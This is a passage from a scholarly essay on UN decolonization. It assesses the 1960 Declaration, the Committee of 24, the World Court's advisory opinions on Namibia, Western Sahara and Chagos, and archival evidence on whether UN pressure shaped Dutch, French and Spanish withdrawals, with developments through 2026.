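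The fourth row fits the theory least well. Among states that were already members in 1959, the number of sponsors was two short of a third. The seventeen new members raised sponsorship above a third. They were in the Assembly because their colonial rulers had already left, so by that measure decolonization produced the tipping point.

The last row covers the critical states, without which the norm could not achieve its aim: Australia, Belgium, Britain, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Portugal, South Africa, Spain and the United States. By this standard the norm had still not tipped in December 1960, although several of the ten had been dismantling their empires for years. Abstaining could be seen as half-acceptance, however, and counting abstentions raises the share from 20 per cent to 100. The threshold can thus fall in 1945, in 1952, in 1960 or later, depending on a choice that the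 theory doesn't settle. The figures don't contradict Finnemore and Sikkink, who offered one third as a rough minimum and not as a trigger, but they don't help to date the tipping point either.

### Before and after the vote

Wadsworth told the Assembly that 34 countries with more than 775 million people had become independent since 1946. Khrushchev's memorandum put the number still under colonial rule at more than 100 million. Both governments had reasons to choose large numbers, and the American total must include India, which never came under the Charter article that Wadsworth credited with bringing about independence. Even so, by these figures, nearly nine-tenths of the people concerned had gained independence before the Declaration.

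About 32 former dependencies had joined the UN by the day of the vote, and about 39 more joined between 1961 and 1975. Most of the territories therefore became independent after the Declaration, although most of the people were already free by then. The territories that remained were small. Ormsby-Gore's colleague told the Assembly that 29 British territories had fewer than a million inhabitants each, and that 14 of those had fewer than 100,000.

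The Declaration therefore came too late to explain the end of empire for most of the people who had lived under it. It could still have mattered for the small territories. Nobody could seriously have called India unready in 1947, but a colonial power might have said for another generation that an island of 80,000 people with one secondary school was unready, and paragraph 3 ruled out that argument. The count can't establish that the Declaration had this effect. Some of the independences that followed were already settled; a London conference had fixed the date of Sierra Leone's in the spring of 1960.

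### What a roll call shows about belief

No government voted against the Declaration, whereas in 1952 fourteen had voted against calling self-determination a right. This is good evidence that open opposition had become embarrassing. Even Macmillan, who thought the text had "no connection with reality", asked only for an abstention when he wrote privately to an ally. Britain told the Assembly it had long accepted that colonialism was an "out-of-date political relationship", at least where it meant the permanent subjection of one people to another. Governments were defending their colonies in the language of the norm, as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect.

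The individual votes show much less about what governments thought. Australia and New Zealand both argued in the debate that colonialism was a necessary transitional phase, but Australia abstained and New Zealand voted yes. The Netherlands and Indonesia both voted for paragraph 6 while holding opposite views of what it meant for New Guinea. The United States abstained, but its officials disagreed about the resolution. The president would have liked to vote yes, the secretary of state reportedly found the text nauseating, and a delegate thought abstaining was a mistake.

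A secret ballot from the same session allows a rough comparison between how governments acted in public and in private. Courtney reports that Portugal, a candidate for a seat on the Security Council, received 46 votes in its final round. Since 89 of the 99 members voted for the Declaration, at least 36 governments must have supported both the end of colonialism and the candidacy of the state most determined to keep its colonies. By the same arithmetic, at least 15 of the 68 governments that voted for Resolution 1542 publicly declared Angola and Mozambique to be colonies and secretly backed Portugal. Council seats depend on alliances and regional bargains, so these governments may have been sincere in opposing colonialism, but they evidently didn't care enough about it to deny Portugal their vote in a secret ballot.

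## The Decolonization Committee and the World Court

The 1960 Declaration did not assign anyone to check whether governments followed it. According to a United Nations survey of General Assembly practice, 39 governments cited it in March 1961, three months after its adoption, when they asked the Assembly to discuss Angola, where a revolt against Portuguese rule had just begun. On 27 November the Assembly passed Resolution 1654 (1961) by 97 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. It noted "with regret" that, with a few exceptions, the Declaration's paragraph on immediate steps towards independence had not been carried out, and that armed repression was continuing "with increasing ruthlessness".

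The resolution set up a Special Committee of 17 states to examine how governments were applying the Declaration and to recommend what to do next. Only three of the 17 (Australia, Britain and the United States) governed dependencies. In Resolution 1810 (1962), the Assembly added seven members, and diplomats began to call the committee the Committee of 24. It now has 29 members but has kept the nickname.

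### A stronger committee than the old one

The UN already had a Committee on Information, which read the reports that administering powers sent under Article 73(e) of the Charter. It worked alongside the Decolonization Committee for two years, and the differences between the two show what the majority had wanted from the start.

| | Committee on Information | Decolonization Committee |
|---|---|---|
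| Membership | Administering powers held half the seats | Administering powers held 3 of the first 17 seats |
| Legal basis | The duty to send reports | The 1960 Declaration |
| Main subject | Economic, social and educational conditions | Progress towards independence |
| Recommendations on a single territory | No | Yes |
| Petitioners | No | Yes |
| Work outside New York | No | Yes, though visits to a territory normally need the administering power's consent |

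The Assembly told the new committee to use "all means which it will have at its disposal", and the committee took this as permission to hear petitioners from any colony. Until then the UN had mostly heard petitioners from trust territories and from South West Africa, a former League mandate that South Africa refused to place under trusteeship. In 1962 the committee travelled to Tangier, Addis Ababa and Dar es Salaam to hear people who could not easily reach New York. In April 1972, without asking Portugal, three of its diplomats crossed from Guinea into parts of Guinea-Bissau that an independence movement controlled.

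The older committee had also changed by its last session, in 1963. The contents page of the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Information from Non-Self-Governing Territories* lists a chapter on political and constitutional developments, a subject on which Belgium had insisted that no state was obliged to give the UN information. The Assembly closed the older committee in December 1963 and gave its work to the new committee.

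Neither committee could order a government to do anything. The Decolonization Committee reviews the list of territories, hears from their governments and petitioners, and sends draft resolutions to the General Assembly, which usually adopts them in December. By 1965 the Assembly was passing separate resolutions on territories such as Aden, Fiji and Mauritius, and one covering 26 smaller territories, from American Samoa to the US Virgin Islands.

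Those 26 allow a rough test of the Committee's influence because the same text covered them all. Thirteen later became independent, alone or as part of a larger state. Niue chose free association with New Zealand, and the Cocos Islands voted to join Australia. The other eleven are still on the list sixty years later, as is Anguilla, which had broken away from St Kitts and Nevis. Evidently a territory could have the Committee's attention and either leave the list or stay on it. Local demand probably mattered more, since British governments of the 1970s were generally glad to grant independence to any small colony whose politicians asked for it.

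### Why Britain and the United States left

Britain and the United States left the Committee in January 1971, after nine years of votes that they usually lost. Some of the majority's demands directly affected their military interests. From 1966 the Assembly declared that military bases in colonial territories were incompatible with the Charter, while the United States had large bases on Guam and was planning one with Britain on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. In October 1970, in a programme marking the Declaration's tenth anniversary, the Assembly called continued colonialism a crime and affirmed the right of colonial peoples to struggle by all necessary means. Both governments voted against the programme.

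Their complaint that the Committee was one-sided had some basis. It made much the same demands about Angola, which was at war, as about islands where hardly anyone was asking for independence. The objection Belgium had raised in the 1950s could also be raised against the Committee's members, which now include China and Russia. In December 1961, a few weeks after it created the Committee, the Assembly passed a resolution on Tibet that invoked self-determination, but Tibet never went on the list. The salt-water test excluded it because it adjoins the rest of China.

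A different criticism comes from people in the territories, some of whom want to leave the list without becoming independent. Gibraltar's voters have twice rejected Spanish sovereignty by enormous margins, and its chief minister still goes to the Committee to ask for the territory's removal from the list. Tokelau, with about 1,500 people, voted in 2006 and 2007 on free association with New Zealand. A majority voted yes both times but fell short of the required two-thirds, so Tokelau remains on the list.

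The best defence of the Committee is that it keeps a record that an administering power cannot end by itself. France stopped reporting on New Caledonia in the 1940s, but the Assembly put the territory back on the list in 1986 over French objections. The record can also be useful long afterwards. In its 1964–65 report, the Committee observed that the constitution of Mauritius, then a British colony, left nearly all authority with London. More than fifty years later, in the International Court of Justice's *Separation of the Chagos (Advisory Opinion)* (2019), the judges quoted that passage when they decided that Mauritian ministers had not freely consented to losing part of their territory.

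### The list in 2026

Seventeen territories, with nearly two million inhabitants, have yet to be decolonized (Mishra, 2026, *UN chief urges renewed push to complete decolonization as 17 territories remain*). The United Nations (2026) names four administering powers.

| Administering power | Territories |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Anguilla, Bermuda, British Virgin Islands, Cayman Islands, Falkland Islands, Gibraltar, Montserrat, Pitcairn, Saint Helena, Turks and Caicos Islands |
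| United States | American Samoa, Guam, US Virgin Islands |
| France | French Polynesia, New Caledonia |
| New Zealand | Tokelau |
| None that the UN recognizes | Western Sahara |

No territory has left the list since East Timor became independent in 2002, and French Polynesia returned to it in 2013. The United Nations' *Special Decolonization Committee Approves 3 Drafts Aimed at Bolstering UN's Support* (2026) reports that the Committee opened the main part of its 2026 session by approving three drafts without a vote. In one, the Committee asks administering powers to send economic, social and educational information, a duty they accepted in 1945. In another, it calls for periodic visiting missions. The third is about publicity.

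At the hearings, the premier of the British Virgin Islands, who was about to negotiate a new constitution with London, asked why his territory could not have provisions that other British territories already had. A petitioner from Guam complained that Washington was "eyeing our oceans" for deep-sea mining. France put its annual support for French Polynesia at €2 billion, about 30 per cent of the territory's output, while a petitioner asked France to "finally open dialogue on decolonization". Spain's delegate answered Gibraltar by invoking territorial integrity, the principle in paragraph 6 of the Declaration.

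Of the territories France administers, New Caledonia, where the indigenous Kanak are a large minority, has the most serious dispute over independence. Under the 1998 Nouméa agreement, France held three referendums on the question. The "no" side won with 57 per cent in 2018 and 53 per cent in 2020. It won about 96 per cent in December 2021, but turnout was below 44 per cent because most supporters of independence boycotted the vote after France refused to postpone it during the pandemic. In 2024 a plan to let settlers who had arrived more recently vote in provincial elections set off deadly riots.

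France can therefore say that it has consulted the people three times, though the independence parties can reply that the last consultation was not real. They also disagree about who the people are, which the Declaration did not settle, because the size of the electorate may decide the outcome. At the 2026 session France's delegate said that provincial elections would take place on 28 June and that his country would stand beside Caledonians through them. Fiji and Papua New Guinea asked the UN to send a visiting mission as soon as possible. The Committee had sent missions in 2014 and 2018. One petitioner, James Shri Bhagwan, asked whether considering New Caledonia every year with no mission, benchmarks or timetable was advancing freedom "or merely managing delay". The Committee has no good answer, because France decides whether to admit a mission and what happens afterwards.

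A petitioner from the Turks and Caicos Islands wanted the Committee to send his territory's case to the International Court of Justice. The Committee cannot do that itself, but the General Assembly can.

### Namibia and Western Sahara

The International Court of Justice, often called the World Court, is the UN's main judicial body. It decides disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, and its judgments bind the parties. It also gives advisory opinions on legal questions from the Assembly, the Security Council and certain other bodies. These opinions are not binding, but they carry great weight as statements of the law. The Court's major rulings on the 1960 Declaration are all advisory opinions.

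The International Court of Justice had angered newly independent states in 1966 by dismissing a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought against South Africa over South West Africa (Namibia). In 1970 the Security Council asked the Court about the legal consequences of South Africa's refusal to leave the territory. South Africa argued that the designers of the League of Nations' mandates in 1919 had intended this type of mandate to be close to annexation. The judges replied in *Namibia (S. W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971) that the League's phrase "sacred trust" was "by definition evolutionary", so they had to interpret it in light of current law. Since 1919 the UN Charter had made self-determination applicable to all non-self-governing territories, and Resolution 1514 was "a further important stage". These changes left "little doubt" that the aim of the trust was self-determination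 and independence. The Court found by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to withdraw.

This gave the Declaration a legal function that its sponsors could not have given it by voting. The judges used it to interpret a binding treaty, without calling the Declaration itself binding. They also noted that all the other mandates had either become independent or come under UN trusteeship, and that only two remained under trusteeship in 1971.

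In the Western Sahara case, the Court had to say more about what the right to self-determination required. Spain was preparing to leave, and Morocco and Mauritania both claimed the territory. In 1974 the Assembly asked the Court what legal ties the territory had with each of them when Spain colonized it in the 1880s. Morocco argued that the Assembly could choose between two principles in the Declaration, self-determination and territorial integrity, and that decolonization might mean returning a province to the country that had lost it. Algeria answered that self-determination was the fundamental principle and that the inhabitants had to decide.

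The International Court of Justice's *Western Sahara (Advisory Opinion)* (1975) mostly supported Algeria's position. It defined self-determination as "the need to pay regard to the freely expressed will of peoples". The Court found some historical ties of allegiance but no tie of territorial sovereignty, and nothing that might affect the application of the Declaration. *Declaration of Judge Ignacio-Pinto* (1975) gives this last conclusion as the judge's only reason for supporting the opinion even in part. Morocco marched into the territory within weeks of the opinion.

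The opinion did not fully settle which principle comes first. If the judges had found that Morocco was sovereign over Western Sahara in 1884, they would have had to say whether that outweighed the wishes of the inhabitants in 1975, and they avoided the question. They also allowed exceptions. The Assembly could dispense with a consultation if a population was not a "people", or if special circumstances made a vote "totally unnecessary". Ifni, a small Spanish enclave on the Moroccan coast, seems to be an example. In 1966 the Assembly asked Spain to arrange Ifni's transfer with Morocco, but to hold a referendum in Western Sahara.

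### How the Chagos Islands left Mauritius

The Chagos Archipelago, more than sixty small islands south of the Maldives, belonged to the British colony of Mauritius. In 1964 the United States chose the largest island, Diego Garcia, for a military base, and Britain decided to detach the archipelago before Mauritius became independent. In *The Mists of Time* (2024), Frost and Murray use British files to reconstruct what followed. On 23 September 1965 Harold Wilson, the prime minister, met the Mauritian premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, in private. Wilson had been advised in a briefing note to frighten Ramgoolam with the possibility of delayed independence. Ramgoolam suggested that the Americans might lease the island in return for buying Mauritian sugar and supplying wheat and rice. Wilson refused, and Ramgoolam conceded the same afternoon.

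Britain paid £3 million and promised to return the islands when it no longer needed them for defence. It created the British Indian Ocean Territory that November and then removed the inhabitants, as many as 2,000 people. Britain had already detached the islands when the Assembly asked it, on 16 December, not to dismember Mauritius. Mauritius became independent in 1968 without them. In 2017 it persuaded the Assembly to ask the Court whether the decolonization of Mauritius had been lawfully completed. The vote was 94 to 15, with 65 abstentions.

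### When self-determination became customary law

Because Britain had abstained on the Declaration and no treaty on the subject bound it in 1965, the case depended on customary international law. A customary rule binds all states, even without a treaty, except those that persistently objected while the rule was forming. To find such a rule, a court needs evidence that states generally behave in a certain way and that they do so because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*.

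The Court reasoned as follows:

1. The relevant period was 1965 to 1968, but later documents could count if they confirmed a rule that already existed.
2. The Charter had made self-determination a purpose of the UN and obliged administering powers to develop self-government, so the whole regime pointed towards the exercise of that right.
3. The Declaration was "a defining moment in the consolidation of State practice". Eighteen countries became independent in 1960, and the peoples of 28 more territories did so during the rest of the decade.
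4. The Declaration was formally a recommendation, but it had "a declaratory character" because of its wording and the way members had adopted it. No state taking part in the vote denied that the right existed.
5. The human rights covenants of 1966 and a declaration on friendly relations that the Assembly adopted by consensus in 1970 confirmed the rule.
6. The right belongs to the people of the whole territory, so an administering power may not detach part of it without their free and genuine consent. Nobody had shown the Court a case since 1960 in which a UN body had accepted such a detachment as lawful.

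Ramgoolam's ministers had agreed to the detachment of the Chagos while they were under British authority, so the Court examined their consent with particular care and found that it did not express the free will of the people. Britain's reports to the UN on Mauritius under Article 73 also counted against it, because for years they had treated the Chagos as part of the colony. By 13 votes to 1, the judges held that Britain must end its administration "as rapidly as possible" and that all UN members had to cooperate to complete the decolonization of Mauritius.

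The Court did not specify the year in which the rule became law. The rule would predate December 1960 if Resolution 1514 declared existing law, but would date from somewhat later if the resolution helped to make the rule by consolidating practice. The Court needed only to show that the rule was in force by November 1965, and that is the safest date to take from the opinion.

This is late for the norm-cascade explanation, since by 1965 nearly all of the people who had lived under colonial rule in 1945 were citizens of independent states. The rule also cannot serve as proof of what caused those independences, because the Court counted them as part of the evidence that the rule was customary law.

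Two sentences in the opinions could mislead a reader on this point. In 1975 the Court wrote that the Declaration had "provided the basis" for the process that created many new states, and in 2019 it saw "a clear relationship" between the Declaration and the independences that followed. But the eighteen independences of 1960 all came before the vote on the Declaration. The judges counted 28 later cases without asking why any government had left. They did not need to ask, because a state's withdrawal counts as practice even if it left because it was bankrupt or losing a war, provided that there is other evidence that states regarded the rule as law.

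### Objections to the Chagos opinion

Britain mainly objected that no binding rule on the territorial integrity of colonies existed in 1965, and that the judges had applied a later standard to an earlier act. The Court did read the 1960 vote a little generously. It said that certain states had justified their abstentions by citing how long self-determination would take. But the American delegate had also objected to the substance of the text, and nearly all the abstainers were colonial powers, whose behaviour the rule was meant to change.

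Frost and Murray checked the British position against the government's own files and found that ministers and legal advisers in the 1960s were well aware of the problem and tried to steer UN bodies away from it. In the early 1980s Margaret Thatcher's attorney-general accepted that "a not implausible case could be made out against us". This evidence undermines the claim that the judges invented the rule half a century later. It doesn't prove that officials in 1965 thought the rule was law, since a government may expect an accusation that it believes is wrong.

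Summers (2019) raises a problem of circularity. The Assembly had asked the Court about obligations "reflected" in Assembly resolutions, but there was little besides those resolutions to base the obligations on. In effect, it was asking the judges to confirm its own power to make law. Judge Patrick Robinson, in a separate opinion (International Court of Justice, 2019), relied on the Court's earlier view that a series of resolutions may show that a belief in a legal duty is gradually forming. That is a fair answer where governments vote for rules that bind themselves, but it is less convincing here because most of those voting had no colonies to give up.

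The American judge Joan Donoghue, the only dissenter on the substance, objected that the Court was deciding a dispute between two states, one of which had not consented. She did not object to an opinion on the law alone. *Placing Sovereignty*, an article on her dissent, quotes a passage in which she wrote that Britain's refusal would not prevent the Court from saying whether a customary right existed in 1965–1968 and what it required. Spain had made a similar complaint about consent in 1975. The Court rejected it partly because nobody was questioning Spain's existing position as the administering power, whereas Mauritius was questioning Britain's position in 2019. Donoghue's objection therefore has some force, but it concerns the Court's role and does not challenge the norm itself.

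The Chagossians have their own reason to be dissatisfied with the opinion. The judges treated self-determination as a right of the people of Mauritius as a whole, and left the Chagossians' resettlement to the General Assembly as a human rights matter. Nobody had consulted the Chagossians about the detachment of the islands in 1965, and the opinion did not entitle them to a separate vote.

### The 2024 opinion on the Occupied Palestinian Territory

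In July 2004, the Court had already applied self-determination outside the Committee's list of colonies, when it recognized the Palestinian people's right to self-determination and found that the wall Israel was building in the Occupied Palestinian Territory breached that right. In July 2024, again at the Assembly's request, it ruled on the occupation as a whole, which covers the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Gaza Strip. It held, by 11 votes to 4, that Israel's continued presence was unlawful and must end "as rapidly as possible", the same words it had used to Britain.

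The Court also said that in a foreign occupation of this kind self-determination is a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside even by treaty. In 2019 it had said only that all states have a legal interest in protecting the right. It added that an occupying power cannot make the right conditional, for example on its own security. Administering powers had attached conditions to self-government for most of the twentieth century, beginning with a people's readiness to govern itself. In September 2024 the General Assembly demanded that Israel withdraw within a year, but Israel did not.

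### Chagos since 2019

In May 2019 the UN General Assembly voted by 116 to 6, with 56 abstentions, to demand that Britain leave the Chagos within six months. British ministers at first replied that the World Court's opinion was only advisory and that the Court had neglected important facts. Pressure then came from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which sided with Mauritius in 2021, as the Human Security Centre's *The right to self determination following the Chagos Archipelago advisory opinion* (2021) reports.

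Negotiations began in 2022, and the two governments signed a treaty in May 2025. Mauritius would gain sovereignty over the whole archipelago and lease Diego Garcia back to Britain for at least 99 years, at a minimum of £120 million a year. According to Anadolu's *British premier seeks to 'recast' UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026), Keir Starmer's government defended the deal as a way to protect the base, because international courts might otherwise rule against Britain's claim. This is fairly good evidence that the rulings affected British policy, although the government's motive was to reduce a legal risk, and it never conceded that its predecessors had broken the law.

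The treaty has not taken effect. Washington welcomed it in 2025, but in January 2026 Donald Trump called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY", and the bill to ratify it ran out of time in May, as ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026) recounts. Some reports attribute his change of mind mainly to the quarrel over Greenland, others to Britain's reluctance to let American bombers use the base against Iran. In September the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said the deal could not go ahead without American support.

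In early November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to "recast the arrangement". At the Commonwealth summit in Antigua, he met his Mauritian counterpart, Navin Ramgoolam, whose father negotiated with Wilson in 1965. They agreed to produce a joint plan by December, according to allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026). Mauritius insists that any talks about the base "must proceed on the basis of our sovereignty" (quoted in Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation*).

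The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) argues that Mauritius tied its sovereignty to the shifting priorities of great powers when it offered the lease. That is true, but Britain probably would not have signed anything that put the base at risk. The Court's opinion led Britain to negotiate, and American objections have so far kept the islands under British administration.

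## What government records show about pressure from the UN

Roll-call votes record what a government did in public, but cabinet minutes, telegrams and internal letters can show why. Historians have been reading the Dutch, American, British and French files on decolonization for decades. These files can help show whether officials in the colonial capitals changed a policy, or brought forward a date for independence, because they expected condemnation at the UN.

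Papers that merely mention the UN prove little, since diplomats posted there wrote about it every day. A private note written before a decision, in which a minister gave criticism at the UN as a reason to leave a colony or to leave it sooner, would be much better evidence. We have to weigh such notes against papers in which the same people worry about guerrillas, budgets or communism. Most files contain some of each, so the order of events often matters more than any single quotation.

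### Indonesia: the Security Council and American aid

Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta proclaimed the Republic of Indonesia in August 1945, two days after Japan announced its surrender. The Dutch returned, signed agreements with the Republic, and attacked it twice. They called both offensives "police actions", in line with their legal position that Indonesia was an internal matter outside the UN's jurisdiction. The Security Council took up the dispute anyway, and in 1947 it set up a Good Offices Committee with one American, one Australian and one Belgian member.

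The Council and the United States put pressure on The Hague at different moments, which makes it possible to separate them to some extent.

| Date | Pressure | What the Dutch did next |
|---|---|---|
| June 1947 | American offer of Marshall aid | Attacked in July |
| August 1947 | Security Council call for a ceasefire | Stopped, and kept most of the ground they had taken |
| 7 December 1948 | American warning that an attack would endanger Marshall aid | Protested, then attacked on 19 December |
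| 24 December 1948 | Security Council call for a ceasefire and the release of the Republic's leaders | Fought on for at least a week and kept the leaders interned |
| 28 January 1949 | Security Council timetable for a transfer of sovereignty by July 1950 | Offered a conference, but would not restore the Republic's government |
| 31 March 1949 | American statement that Congress would refuse military aid without a settlement | Reached a preliminary agreement in May and transferred sovereignty in December |

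In *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49*, the economic historian Pierre van der Eng (1988) used Dutch and American primary sources to challenge the popular account that Washington forced the Dutch out of Indonesia by threatening their Marshall aid, the American money that was helping to rebuild Western Europe. He found that neither the American offer of 1947 nor the threat of 1948 kept the Dutch cabinet from attacking.

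The threat did not last long. Gouda and Brocades Zaalberg (2002), in *American Visions of the Netherlands East Indies/Indonesia*, recount that the Dutch ambassador called the American note of 7 December "unjust" and "indecent". The next day the State Department replaced it with one that no longer threatened aid to the Netherlands itself. Washington feared that the Dutch would denounce the whole Marshall Plan as a device for bullying small countries. After the attack it suspended only new aid to the Indies. The Dutch Australian Cultural Centre's summary of van der Eng's article describes the suspension as largely symbolic, because the Americans had already authorized $61 million of the colony's $64 million and deliveries continued.

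In December the Security Council could not agree to demand a Dutch withdrawal, partly because the Soviet Union would not vote for the American text and the Americans and British would not support the Soviet one. *Diplomatie en geweld* (Kemperman, Keizer and van den Berge 2022), a Dutch study of the war's international side, shows that there was little support for going further. One British diplomat thought the Dutch had behaved "wrongly and obstinately and foolishly" but opposed sanctions against a Western power. France took the same position. In February 1949 the American representative at the UN advised Washington that friendly governments should press the Dutch bilaterally and that the Council should preferably not impose sanctions.

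Dutch policy changed between February and May 1949, partly for internal reasons. In 1947 the prime minister, Louis Beel, had warned that the Netherlands would go bankrupt if it left Indonesia. By early 1949 Hans Hirschfeld, the official in charge of Marshall aid, was arguing that Dutch firms no longer needed Dutch rule, and that an independent Indonesia could guarantee their property and profits by treaty.

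Pressure also came from Washington. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949) records what Dean Acheson told the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, a few days before they signed the North Atlantic Treaty. Acheson said Americans thought that "the Dutch were wrong" and guilty of aggression, and that support was growing in the Senate for an amendment to end aid to the Netherlands. Without a settlement in Indonesia, he said, there was "no chance whatever" that Congress would pay for Dutch military supplies. The Dutch ambassador answered that his government could understand conditions that applied to everyone, such as cutting off aid to any country against which the Security Council had voted sanctions. Acheson replied that they were dealing with "hard political facts", not a question of principle.

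A purely material explanation does not easily account for that reply. The Dutch government faced a budget problem, but by Acheson's account Congress was turning to financial pressure because American voters disapproved of what the Dutch had done. Those voters may have objected less to colonial rule than to an attack on a government during UN-sponsored talks.

American officials also had their own reasons. In September 1948 Hatta's government had crushed a communist revolt at Madiun, in eastern Java, and the State Department came to see him as the best barrier to communism in the archipelago. Two days before the Dutch attack, the planner George Kennan advised that losing the Republic's leaders would hurt the United States more than the fall of the Dutch cabinet. Kemperman and colleagues quote another official who privately summarized American policy as "We are pursuing our own interests".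 They also judge that Indonesia owed its independence far more to the determination of its people than to foreign diplomats. Guerrilla resistance continued after the second offensive, and the Dutch army could not end it.

The Security Council thus played a smaller but real part. Its January resolution set a deadline and gave a UN commission the power to make proposals by majority vote, and American diplomats then worked within that framework. In a note of 12 March 1949, *The Department of State to the Netherlands Embassy*, the US State Department urged the Dutch to fulfil the resolution's "basic purposes and objectives" and referred the detailed conditions to the commission. But the Americans didn't want more debate. According to the Truman Library's *Memorandum to Mr. Rusk* (1949), in April they asked the General Assembly's Australian president, who was eager to put Indonesia on the agenda,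 to wait. They said a public argument would spoil delicate negotiations, and that the item could be added later if the talks failed.

The Council's resolutions would probably have achieved little without American pressure, judging by what the Dutch did in December. It is harder to say what the Americans would have done without the Council. They might have pressed for the same settlement, but without a timetable that other governments had endorsed.

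### Algeria in the General Assembly

Algeria was legally part of France, divided into departments like those of the mainland, with about a million European inhabitants and some nine million Muslims. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in November 1954. Like Belgium in the dispute over colonial reports, France claimed domestic jurisdiction, under Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. The Assembly argued about Algeria at every regular session from 1955 to 1961. These are the main votes in the UN's records:

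| Date | Question before the Assembly | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| September 1955 | Whether to discuss Algeria at all | Passed, 28–27–5 |
| February 1957 | Hope for "a peaceful, democratic and just solution" | Passed, 77–0 |
| December 1957 | Wish for talks, noting a Moroccan and Tunisian offer to mediate | Passed, 80–0 |
| December 1958 | The Algerians' right to independence | Failed, 35–18–28 |
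| December 1959 | Their right to self-determination, and talks to apply it | Failed, 39–22–20 |
| December 1960 | Their right to self-determination and independence | Passed, 63–8–27 |
| December 1961 | Renewed negotiations, with Algeria's territory intact | Passed, 62–0–38 |

The French delegation walked out after the Assembly voted in 1955 to discuss Algeria, and returned in November when the Assembly agreed to drop the subject. In 1957 French ministers spoke in the debates but denied that the Assembly could recommend anything. From 1958 France stayed away from the debates. The draft resolution of December 1958 fell one vote short of the required two-thirds of votes cast for and against. The United States abstained, which infuriated the French.

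The sociologist Sadia Saeed (2021), in *Decolonization Struggles at the United Nations*, thinks that existing accounts of decolonization pay too little attention to the arguments themselves. In the Algerian debates she finds two opposed discourses, or ways of describing the conflict that carry their own standards of judgment. The "metrocentric civilizational" discourse presented France as the source of progress and Algeria as a French responsibility, while the "anticolonial internationalist" discourse presented Algeria as part of a worldwide problem that other states were entitled to judge. Each side had its own idea of human rights and of development. The French could therefore defend their position in terms of rights, pointing to citizenship, schools and investment, and to the FLN's killing of civilians. The FLN's supporters could point to French torture and to the Assembly's statement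 that self-determination came before other rights.

Saeed attributes the victory of the anticolonial discourse to the growing number of states that rallied to the Algerian cause. The votes partly support this. Support rose by 24 votes between 1959 and 1960, when only 17 states joined the UN, so at least seven older members must have switched to voting yes. But the French president, Charles de Gaulle, had already offered the Algerians self-determination in a broadcast on 16 September 1959. France's friends could therefore vote for the principle in 1960 without contradicting him, although he would hardly have welcomed it. The larger majorities came after French policy changed, so they can't have caused the change.

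Fear that the UN General Assembly would endorse Algerian independence could have influenced de Gaulle. He spoke the day after the Assembly opened its session, nine months after it had come within one vote of doing so, and that timing suggests he had the Assembly in mind. But the Assembly is more likely to have influenced the date of his broadcast than his decision to let Algeria go, and he was famously rude about the UN, which he called a *machin*, a thingamajig.

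French and Algerian archives confirm that Paris took foreign opinion very seriously. *A Diplomatic Revolution* (Connelly 2002) draws on both, along with British, American and Tunisian sources. French officials hired Madison Avenue public relations firms and took American journalists and members of Congress on trips to Algeria. They once considered denouncing unsympathetic American diplomats to Joseph McCarthy, the senator who hunted communists in the State Department. The North Africans courted many of the same people, and their nationalist parties opened permanent offices in New York (Thomas 2001, *France Accused*). Thomas also finds that both sides exploited ambiguities in the UN Charter. Much of this effort targeted Washington, which helped to arm and finance France, and the General Assembly was a good place to embarrass a French ally in front of American reporters.

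France left Algeria even though its army had broken up most of the FLN's large units inside the country by 1960, so the military situation alone doesn't explain the withdrawal. But de Gaulle did have other reasons to leave. Connelly quotes him asking how "the French body could absorb ten million Muslims", who would soon be twenty million and then forty. If Algerians were French, they were entitled to move to France and vote there, which he did not want. He also complained about the cost. At a press conference in April 1961, he said that decolonization was in France's interest and was therefore its policy, perhaps because a French audience would rather hear about interest than surrender.

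The demographic argument also depends on norms. In 1930 France ruled millions of Algerians without giving most of them the rights of citizens, so it did not need to ask whether it could absorb them. De Gaulle had to choose between equality and separation because ruling them as subjects was no longer defensible, in France or abroad. His question does not mention the UN, but he may well have thought the point too obvious to state.

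### France south of the Sahara, 1960

Fourteen French territories in sub-Saharan Africa became independent in 1960. None of them was fighting a war on the Algerian scale, though France had fought the UPC in Cameroon. Two years earlier, de Gaulle had offered the colonies a choice between self-government within a French Community and immediate independence without French help. Only Guinea chose independence, and France punished it by withdrawing French officials and money.

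Hanzawa (2003), in *An Invisible Surrender*, reports that many historians link de Gaulle's change of course to Algeria. On this account, he gave way on other territories to avoid a serious clash with the anticolonial majority at the UN over Algeria, which mattered most to him. If that is correct, France did change both policy and timing because it expected condemnation, though in places where it was not the main target of criticism.

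The timing is consistent with pressure from the UN. De Gaulle accepted a request for independence from the Mali Federation, a union of Senegal and the French Sudan, in Dakar on 13 December 1959, the day after the General Assembly voted on Algeria. The one-day gap is weak evidence by itself, but he knew when the debate was coming. The policy also helped France somewhat at the UN. In December 1960, several of the new states were cautious about Algeria and opposed a paragraph that would have had the UN run a referendum there.

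Two other explanations for France's withdrawal involve only French and African politics. The historian Frederick Cooper has shown how African trade unions and politicians used their French citizenship to demand French wages and benefits, which made the empire very expensive to run on equal terms. France also lost little influence at first by granting independence, because it kept military bases, a common currency tied to the franc, and advisers in many ministries.

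The UN had a more direct effect through its trust territories. By early 1959 the Assembly had arranged to end the trusteeship in French Cameroon on 1 January 1960. Leaders in Dakar and Abidjan could hardly tell their voters that their own territories were less ready for independence than Cameroon. This seems a likelier route for UN influence than embarrassment alone, although it doesn't explain why France had agreed to the date for Cameroon.

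The archival evidence that UN pressure mattered is stronger for Spain, the weakest of the European colonial powers in Africa. Hanzawa cites an article by Alicia Campos on Equatorial Guinea, which became independent in 1968. The article concludes that the UN's role was "fundamental" to the timing, the actors' strategies and the results.

### Britain's timetable, 1959–1961

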